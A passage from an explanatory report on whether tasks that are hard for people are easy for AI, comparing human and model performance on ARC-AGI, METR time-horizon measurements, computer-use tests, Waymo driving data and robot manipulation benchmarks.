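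This is a real inversion, but it depends on the easy question looking like a famous hard one. People make the same kind of mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. The gap was also closing, from 62 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 13 for o3, and on the set of 64 puzzles o3 did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

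Malek and colleagues also lengthened simple tasks such as counting words or working out whether a logical formula is true. When choosing among four options, o1 was right about 99% of the time on the shallowest formulas and about 39% of the time on the deepest. Small errors add up over many steps. People also make more mistakes as a tedious task gets longer, so longer tasks are harder for both people and models, even though each step is easy.

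### The ARC-AGI tests

The best-known tests on which people beat AI are those in the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, has simple games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the goal is and how to reach it.

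| Test | People | AI at or near launch | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% in the first competition, in 2020 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two people solved every task | Low single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Baseline of 100% | Below 0.5% | 100% |

The human results for the first two versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition to solve ARC-AGI-2. The best of more than 15,000 entries scored 24%. The latest scores come from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests.

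For a few months, ARC-AGI-3 was a dramatic case of inversion. NBot's *What are the top scores on ARC-AGI-3 benchmark?* (2026) lists 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.26% for GPT-5.4 shortly after the launch in March 2026. Yet GPT-5.4 got 99.5% of the text-only questions right in the first German medical exam. The next models also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

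Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in mid-2026, up from a previous record of 7.8%. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, and the best models from Google and Anthropic scored 99% and 98%. Smaller models were still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but less than 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

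Some of the difficulty came from the way people ran the test. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions, at a lower cost and a lower reasoning setting. OpenAI had already argued that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Opus 5 with two extra settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* includes Chollet's reply that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but software built for the test is not. A good part of the apparent failure to reason may therefore have come from models losing track of what they had already worked out.

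These tests can also sound easier for people than they are. ARC Prize kept a task in ARC-AGI-2 if at least two people solved it, and between two and ten people tried each one. If ten people try a task that 70% of people fail, there is still an 85% chance that at least two will solve it. Many people could therefore fail many of the tasks even if "humans can solve every task." With so few people per task, the results are also too rough to show whether the tasks that are hardest for people are the hardest for models.

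The ARC-AGI tests show that human and machine difficulty are still inverted in isolated areas, where untrained people succeed and a model that passes professional exams does not. The tests also count against the strict form of Moravec's paradox, under which abstract reasoning should be easy for machines, because the games isolate that skill, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

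Some test designers look for tasks that people can solve and models can't, so their tests can't establish a general inverse correlation, however many there are. The order in which models succeeded on different tests is more informative. GPT-6 Astra, the model that nearly completed the simple new games of ARC-AGI-3, was also the one that solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. If machines gained abilities in the reverse of the human order, they should have mastered the hardest mathematics long before they could play such games.

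## Does the time a task takes people predict where AI fails?

Human and machine difficulty correlate much more closely when researchers measure human difficulty by time and use tasks that take people from a second to more than a day. In software and AI research, tasks that take people longer are consistently harder for AI agents, which is the best evidence against the inverse relation. The correlation is weaker in other kinds of work. In early 2025, an agent that could do programming tasks that take people an hour would often fail at website tasks that take people a few minutes.

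### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly all the questions and later ones pass nearly all of them. METR wanted a scale that could cover both the weak language models of 2019 and agents that carry out whole projects, so Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a professional about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

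1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR had no usable times, its researchers estimated the length.
2. Each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
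3. For each agent, a computer finds the curve that best predicts success from task length:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response model with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's estimated difficulty.

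Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, which is about average for METR's tasks. A 15-minute task is three halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the agent succeeds about 86% of the time. A four-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the log-odds are −0.6 and the agent succeeds about 35% of the time. The agent succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

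The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the best horizon doubled about every seven months.

The models failed more often on tasks that took people longer, which is the opposite of what the inverse relation predicts. The logarithm of human time accounted for 80% to 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate across tasks, a correlation of about 0.9 between human and machine difficulty. No correlation from written tests was above 0.56.

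Part of the reason is that METR's longest tasks take people about 100,000 times as long as its shortest, whereas exam questions differ much less in the time they take. If METR's tasks had only a quarter of their spread in log time, a correlation of 0.9 would fall to about 0.46.

Some of the correlation may also come from the difference between answering one question and carrying out a project. The 66 shortest tasks are single steps, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a sudden drop in success between these and the longer ones. Even so, an inverse relation would have made the longest tasks the easiest for AI, and the results are far from that.

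### Why longer tasks are harder

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seem to know how to do each step but struggle to string many steps together. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 50 steps in a row 61% of the time and 200 steps 13% of the time. Halving its error rate lets it complete about twice as many steps with the same chance of success. Steady improvement in reliability can therefore make the horizon grow exponentially.

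Kwa and colleagues found some support for this when they read failed attempts. In 20 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, the agent either kept repeating an action that didn't work or gave up too early. Only six came from mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic. OpenAI's later model o1 rarely repeated failed actions, but it gave up too early in half of its 32 failures.

The experts also failed more often at long tasks. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at the others. This comparison is rough because people often failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI, as Thomas Kwa explained in a January 2026 note for METR. But it suggests that METR's result would still hold if human difficulty were measured by failure rate instead of time.

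METR also defines a long task in a way that favours the explanation from steps. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Tedious work that people could easily divide, such as searching a pile of documents, does not count as long. The horizon is therefore weak evidence about how AI handles chores that take people a long time but whose parts don't depend on each other.

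The time a task takes people predicts AI failure very well across METR's tasks, even though all of them can be checked automatically. This counts against the view that AI learns tasks with checkable answers first, since on that view human time should hardly matter among these tasks. A defender of the view could reply that short programming exercises are far more common in training text than eight-hour projects. That may be part of the explanation, but the pattern can be explained without it, because longer tasks chain more steps together.

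### What human time leaves out

A two-hour horizon could mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

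GPT-5 got the same result on all six attempts for about two-thirds of those two-hour tasks. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, that would have happened for only about 3% of them. Something other than length must therefore make GPT-5 succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others.

The same is true of other models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If a model's chance of success depended only on human time and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

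Nguyen and Fithian also let the relation between human time and AI difficulty take whatever rising shape fitted best, instead of assuming a straight line. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly any harder for the models than two-minute ones, although they take people 15 times as long. Raising AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

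They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much models have improved at software, even where the minutes are less meaningful than they seem.

How long a task takes a competent programmer also depends on how well they know the project. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a few real pieces of work on METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The contractors' times better predicted how well AI agents would do, which makes sense because an agent is also new to the code. METR's published horizons are measured in the time a task takes people with little or no background in the project.

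Agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones that take people equally long. Kwa and colleagues found this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

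### Other kinds of task

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The post treats human time as too weak a predictor of failure if the slope β is below 0.25 for most models, meaning that the odds of failure rise by less than 28% when a task takes people twice as long. At METR's usual slope of 0.6, the odds rise by 82%.

The table includes the workplace study by Mertens and colleagues for comparison.

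| Tasks | Human measure | Is more of it harder for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | Time | Yes, with a slope of about 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, competitive programming | Time | Yes, with a much steeper slope |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | Time | Clearly for GPT-4 Turbo, only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME, questions about videos | Length of the video | Too little to give a horizon |
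| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Price of the job | No significant relation for o1 |
| OSWorld and WebArena, using software and websites | Time | Untested, because METR lacked results for individual tasks |
| Written tasks from US jobs | Time | Slightly, with a slope of about 0.08 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. That drop is small for such a large difference in length, probably because a video's length is a poor guide to how long people would take to answer a question about it. METR suggests that a question about a long video needs about as many steps as a question about a short one. People can also skip through a video.

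It is more puzzling that the price of freelance work didn't predict success, since a job that pays more should usually take longer and the work resembles METR's own tasks. Kwa wrote in the January note for METR that he still couldn't explain this.

On GPQA Diamond, the relation faded as models approached the top score, again because of saturation. Some of the few remaining failures may come from errors in the answer key, which are unrelated to how long a question takes people. A flat slope for the best model therefore isn't evidence that questions that take people longer have become easier for AI than quicker ones.

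The results on written job tasks are harder to explain away. Mertens and colleagues found that success fell slightly on longer tasks, with a decline equivalent to a slope of 0.08. That is about a seventh of the slope on METR's tasks and well below METR's cut-off.

A time horizon is almost meaningless when the slope is that flat. Taken literally, the study's fitted curve gives its average model a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, while METR's revised horizon for GPT-5, one of the strongest models of August 2025, was about three and a half hours. The study's figure is so high because success starts at a moderate level and hardly falls with task length, so the curve doesn't cross 50% until tasks are very long.

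In the workplace study, Mertens and colleagues estimate that every 2.7 months, new models reach the old success rate on tasks twice as long. This doubling time is shorter than METR's, but by the same arithmetic, with a slope of 0.08, each doubling is equivalent to a rise of only about two percentage points in the success rate.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may depend on how many of a task's steps depend on earlier ones. One wrong line in a program can make everything after it fail, whereas a mistake in one paragraph of a long report seldom ruins the next, even if the report takes a person all day to write. If this is right, human time predicts machine difficulty when a task takes long because it has many dependent steps. It hardly does so when the task takes long because there are many pages to write, though even then the relation is not inverse.

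### How an inversion can remain between domains

The July 2025 study also found that horizons differ between domains. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in OSWorld and WebArena, where an agent has to operate ordinary software or websites.

Even if longer tasks are harder for AI within each domain, a task that takes people longer in one domain can be easier for AI than a shorter task in another. When the slope is the same in both domains, success depends only on a task's length divided by the horizon for its domain. If the horizon is 50 times longer for programming than for computer use, a programming task will be easier for AI than a computer-use task unless it takes people at least 50 times as long.

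Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for computer use, with a slope of 0.6 for both.

| Domain | Time for people | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 minutes | 41% |
| Computer use | 6 minutes | 28% |
| Computer use | 12 minutes | 17% |
| Programming | 15 minutes | 84% |
| Programming | 30 minutes | 74% |
| Programming | 60 minutes | 61% |

Within each domain, the tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and AI, but across all six tasks the rank correlation between human and machine difficulty is −0.54. That correlation could be positive if the tasks had different lengths. METR's strong correlation therefore can't rule out Moravec's original claim, because METR's suite has almost no tasks that test seeing or moving.

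The gap in computer use looks like a small version of Moravec's paradox. OSWorld's developers found that three-quarters of the failures they examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR notes that inaccurate clicking might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because METR had only overall scores for these tests and had to assume a slope of 0.6. If the true slope is flatter or steeper, the horizons could be very different.

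Whether such a gap lasts depends on how fast each domain improves. Computer-use horizons were doubling about as fast as the others, so they trailed by roughly two years. Tesla's self-driving software was doubling its horizon only about every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time, so the gap between programming and driving was widening. The gap for physical work may be similar in size. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on METR's original software tasks.

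These figures are from 2025, and computer use in particular has since improved. They still show why the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, unless you also know what kind of task it is.

### METR's estimates in 2026

As AI agents improved, METR began to run out of tasks that the agents couldn't do. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the previous suite. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

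The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. As a result, progress looked faster, with the best horizon doubling about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old suite.

Alexander Barry examined weaknesses in these estimates in a March 2026 note for METR. About 80% of the estimated task lengths are probably within a factor of four of the true length, so the errors can be large. The longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high, just as the highest scores on an unreliable exam tend to include some luck. That would make the best models' horizons look too long.

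Barry's note shows how much a single time horizon can depend on which tasks are included. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose details are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Barry suspects the drop mostly reflects how well Opus 4.6 does on a handful of research tasks about improving a program's performance.

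In the other example, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. So even in the domain where human time predicts AI difficulty best, a strong agent sometimes fails at tasks that take people a few minutes.

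In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours. If the fitted curve has its usual slope, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 37% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite has almost no tasks that it would usually fail. For such an agent, the curve depends heavily on a few tasks and on the assumption that it keeps the same shape beyond them.

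Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the time a task takes people should consistently predict how hard it is for AI. The relation could be flat again for tasks that take people a week, as it was for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes, or it could be unusually steep.

Newsroom America reports that some AI abilities are still improving exponentially on the longer tasks in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to the update's title, these abilities are getting harder to measure.

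The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

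This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know how fast software agents are improving. It matters less for the inverse relation, which is that tasks harder for people are easier for AI at a given time. Errors in task lengths would usually weaken the measured correlation, so the true correlation on METR's tasks may be even stronger than the published one.

### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

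In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its own employees' work in *Research acceleration*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

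Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data refute the most influential forecasts of AI progress. He compares OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4, with those expected from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The horizon expected from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's chart or *AI 2027* would predict.

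Naam puts the expected 80% horizon of the best AI at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam compared them with horizons he estimated by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into METR's hours, not with horizons METR had measured. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is far outside the range in which METR considers its May suite reliable, and a 50% horizon would be even longer. The ratio also depends heavily on which model is used. The ratio of 33 compares OpenAI's internal result with an OpenAI model, while the ratio of 133 appears to use the best model from any company.

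How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR bases its horizons on the times of people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's figures use the times of researchers who know the code well, a task that takes them 12 minutes might take a contractor between one and three and a half hours, judging by the differences METR found among people working on its own code. That difference alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7.

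Tasks that nobody could complete would have an even larger effect at 80%. One of the objections that Naam lists in an addendum concerns such tasks. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers give to agents are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea can't work. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, the impossible tasks would cut its 80% horizon by four-fifths, but its 50% horizon by only a third. METR's suite has few such tasks, because METR tries to remove any that are broken or unclear.

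Naam may still be right about real work. METR warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's job, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa expects tests with automatic scoring to overestimate real performance, because AI companies can train models on anything a computer can score. The weak results on Epoch AI's own work, which Hong reported the same month, are consistent with this. Naam's numbers are a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of what agents will do in an office, but the size of the gap between the chart and office performance is very uncertain.

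But his figures don't support the inverse relation. If OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 12 minutes and 46% of tasks that take about three hours, then longer tasks are harder for them, as on METR's suite. If both numbers describe the same agents and a similar mix of work, the slope is about 0.4, which is flatter than METR's 0.6 but far steeper than the 0.08 for written job tasks. The agents' 50% horizon would then be roughly two hours.

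An earlier post in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This may be compatible with a horizon of two hours. With a slope of 0.4, an agent with that horizon would still complete about one in five tasks that take three working days, and it would presumably do better on the well-defined ones.

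Success rates at OpenAI vary with the kind of work at least as much as with task length. The rate is 79% for checking training runs and 25% for complex inference programming. With METR's usual slope, tasks would have to be 16 times as long to lower success that much. Length may explain some of the gap, since a check is probably quicker than a programming project. But a researcher choosing what to give an agent would probably learn more from the kind of task than from whether it takes a person 20 minutes or an hour.

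## Are perception and physical skill still behind?

Moravec originally claimed that reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard. In late 2026 this is still true of handling objects, because the best systems fail at chores such as loading a dishwasher. It is no longer true of using a computer screen or driving on city streets, and machines are catching up with humans on simple visual puzzles.

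### Seeing

*BabyVision* (2026) tests visual skills that people develop before they can read, using 388 questions of 22 types. Adults averaged 94.1%. The best model scored 49.7%, below six-year-olds. Yet such models do well on picture questions that require knowledge and reasoning, a contrast the paper calls "an inverted profile of competence".

Part of the difficulty may come from having to answer in words. Many of the questions are easiest to solve by drawing, as when someone traces a route through a maze with a finger. In a second version of the test, models therefore answer by producing an image.

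The gap between models and adults shrank from 44 points to 26 in about five months. LLM Stats (2026) lists a score of 68.5% in June for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi still made five times as many mistakes as adults did. The list includes only four models and predates the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

This supports a narrow version of Moravec's claim. Models have been able to name what is in a photograph since the advances of 2012, but they are less reliable when the answer depends on exactly where things are. *Artificial Effort* provides another example, in which models miscounted zeros.

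### Operating a computer

People complete 72.4% of the tasks in *OSWorld*, the standard test of computer use, according to gentic.news. The June score below also comes from gentic.news, the three earliest scores come from Greverse, and the August ones come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
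| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.8% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

The later scores are from a revised version of the test, so the comparison with people is approximate. But a lead of 14 points or more is too large for the revision to matter much. By June, about ten models had passed the human score.

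Fable 5's result is the most relevant to Moravec's claim, though not the highest, because the model had to find each button by looking and then click on it. Agents were worst at this in 2025, when METR found computer use far behind programming. Some other systems in the full table combine several models or get extra help, such as a text description of everything on the screen. Fable 5 had no such description and could not write code to carry out its actions.

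The gap has closed on this test. But the tasks are short, so the scores can't show whether an agent could do a day's office work on screen as reliably as it can write a day's worth of code. The order of events also fits poorly with the inverse relation, since models matched people at routine desktop tasks about nine months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### Driving

The largest record of driverless cars comes from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious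 injuries or worse, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or about 3 instead of 58.

Independent researchers found a smaller but still large advantage in earlier data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities between 2021 and 2024. Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The two studies count different kinds of crash, so the larger reduction in Waymo's own study does not show that its cars improved.

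Waymo limits its cars to urban roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The cars have also driven too few miles for a firm comparison of deaths, since American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

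The car presumably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to go around them. Its mistake was about what a police roadblock means, which is closer to Minsky's common sense than to vision or steering. So the episode is weak evidence that machines still can't see and move well enough to drive.

AI also learned to drive well before it could do some hard mathematics, the reverse of the order that Moravec's paradox suggests. By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars were already crashing less often than human drivers, but in mid-2025 AI still failed nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

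Automated driving arrived early partly because driving tolerates small errors. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robots for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. They found robots navigating commercially on streets, in warehouses and under water, while most work that involves handling objects was still in the laboratory.

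### How a model moves a robot arm

Most of the leading robots that handle objects use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how the first such model, Google's RT-2, worked in 2023.

1. The model receives a picture from the robot's camera and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. (Her photograph is on the counter.)
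2. It answers with a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", in the same way that a chatbot answers with words.
3. The robot treats three of the numbers as a position for its gripper, three as an angle, and the last as how far to open or close.
4. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the model gets the same question again. A simple task can take dozens of rounds.

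RT-2 began as a model already trained on text and images from the internet. To teach it the numbers that represent robot movements, Google had people operate 13 robots by remote control in three test kitchens. Over 17 months they recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations, about 20 a day for each robot. None of these involved Taylor Swift, but the model had learned what she looked like from the internet and connected this to movements it had learned in the kitchens.

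RT-2 was slow and imprecise. It divided each direction of movement into 256 steps. If the gripper could travel a metre, each step was about four millimetres, too coarse for putting a key in a lock. The largest version produced only one to three commands a second, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

Williams describes a newer approach in which a general language model controls the robot directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to. It briefly ranked first on the robot benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of models built for robots, but it stops for seconds at a time to work out the next movement. Haoxiang You, a Yale doctoral student, told Williams that it was "not very useful" yet but had shocked people in the field.

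### What robots can and can't handle

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, each model had five practice attempts and could keep its notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts in rooms it had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

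The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor belt. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

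Tests on real robot arms show a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The block can be centimetres off and still land in the bowl, but the arm has to position the puzzle piece almost exactly and press on it without pushing it askew.

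Models often identify the right action but fail to carry it out. In one test in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), an agent had to sit down. GPT-6 Astra found the seat in six attempts, and in five it came within 20 centimetres and gave a command to sit, but it never sat down. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got that far in seven of eight attempts and also never sat down. GPT-6 Astra completed 76 of the study's 182 object-handling tasks.

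*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes a simulated contest called RoboColiseum that compared four general models with models made for robots. The general models were far better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to one of the specialised models at general handling, which included opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once the instruction mentioned the handles. It had lacked practical knowledge, or at least failed to apply it, so not every handling failure is evidence of poor motor control.

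These results will date quickly. Ember-0 tests a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Over two years, the odds that the leading system would outscore a fixed rival from 2024 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks. General language models now hold the top two places.

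Even so, the top language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts another year, the leading system will finish nine in ten, and each success will take three minutes and cost $12. Nearly all of that saving would come from fewer failures, since an attempt already takes three minutes and costs about $11.50. At the slower two-year pace, the leading system would finish only about a quarter of the tasks, so the forecast depends heavily on three months of data.

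### From demonstration to daily use

A video of a robot doing a chore once is weak evidence that it could do the chore every day. Rivière and Denain's survey therefore separates tasks that robots have done in a laboratory from those they do in pilot projects or for paying customers. Its findings are from February 2026, before general models became good at controlling robots, but the distinction is still useful.

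Google DeepMind's trial at Mercedes-Benz is mixed evidence on whether physical skill is still behind. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the vision-language-action model used in the trial. In working car plants in Hungary and Germany, an Apptronik humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports a 96% success rate, but Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, a container of ten would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

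Siemens has disclosed more about a humanoid that moved containers in its own logistics operation. The robot made 60 moves an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded over 90% of the time. The table compares these two cases with others from Rivière and Denain's survey.

| Stage | Task | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Sorting parcels for an hour (Figure) | 95% | A quarter of a worker's |
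| Demonstration | Folding clothes (Physical Intelligence) | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | A fifth of a person's on simple items, a tenth or less on jeans |
| Trial at a working site | Sorting brackets (Mercedes-Benz) | 96% | Undisclosed |
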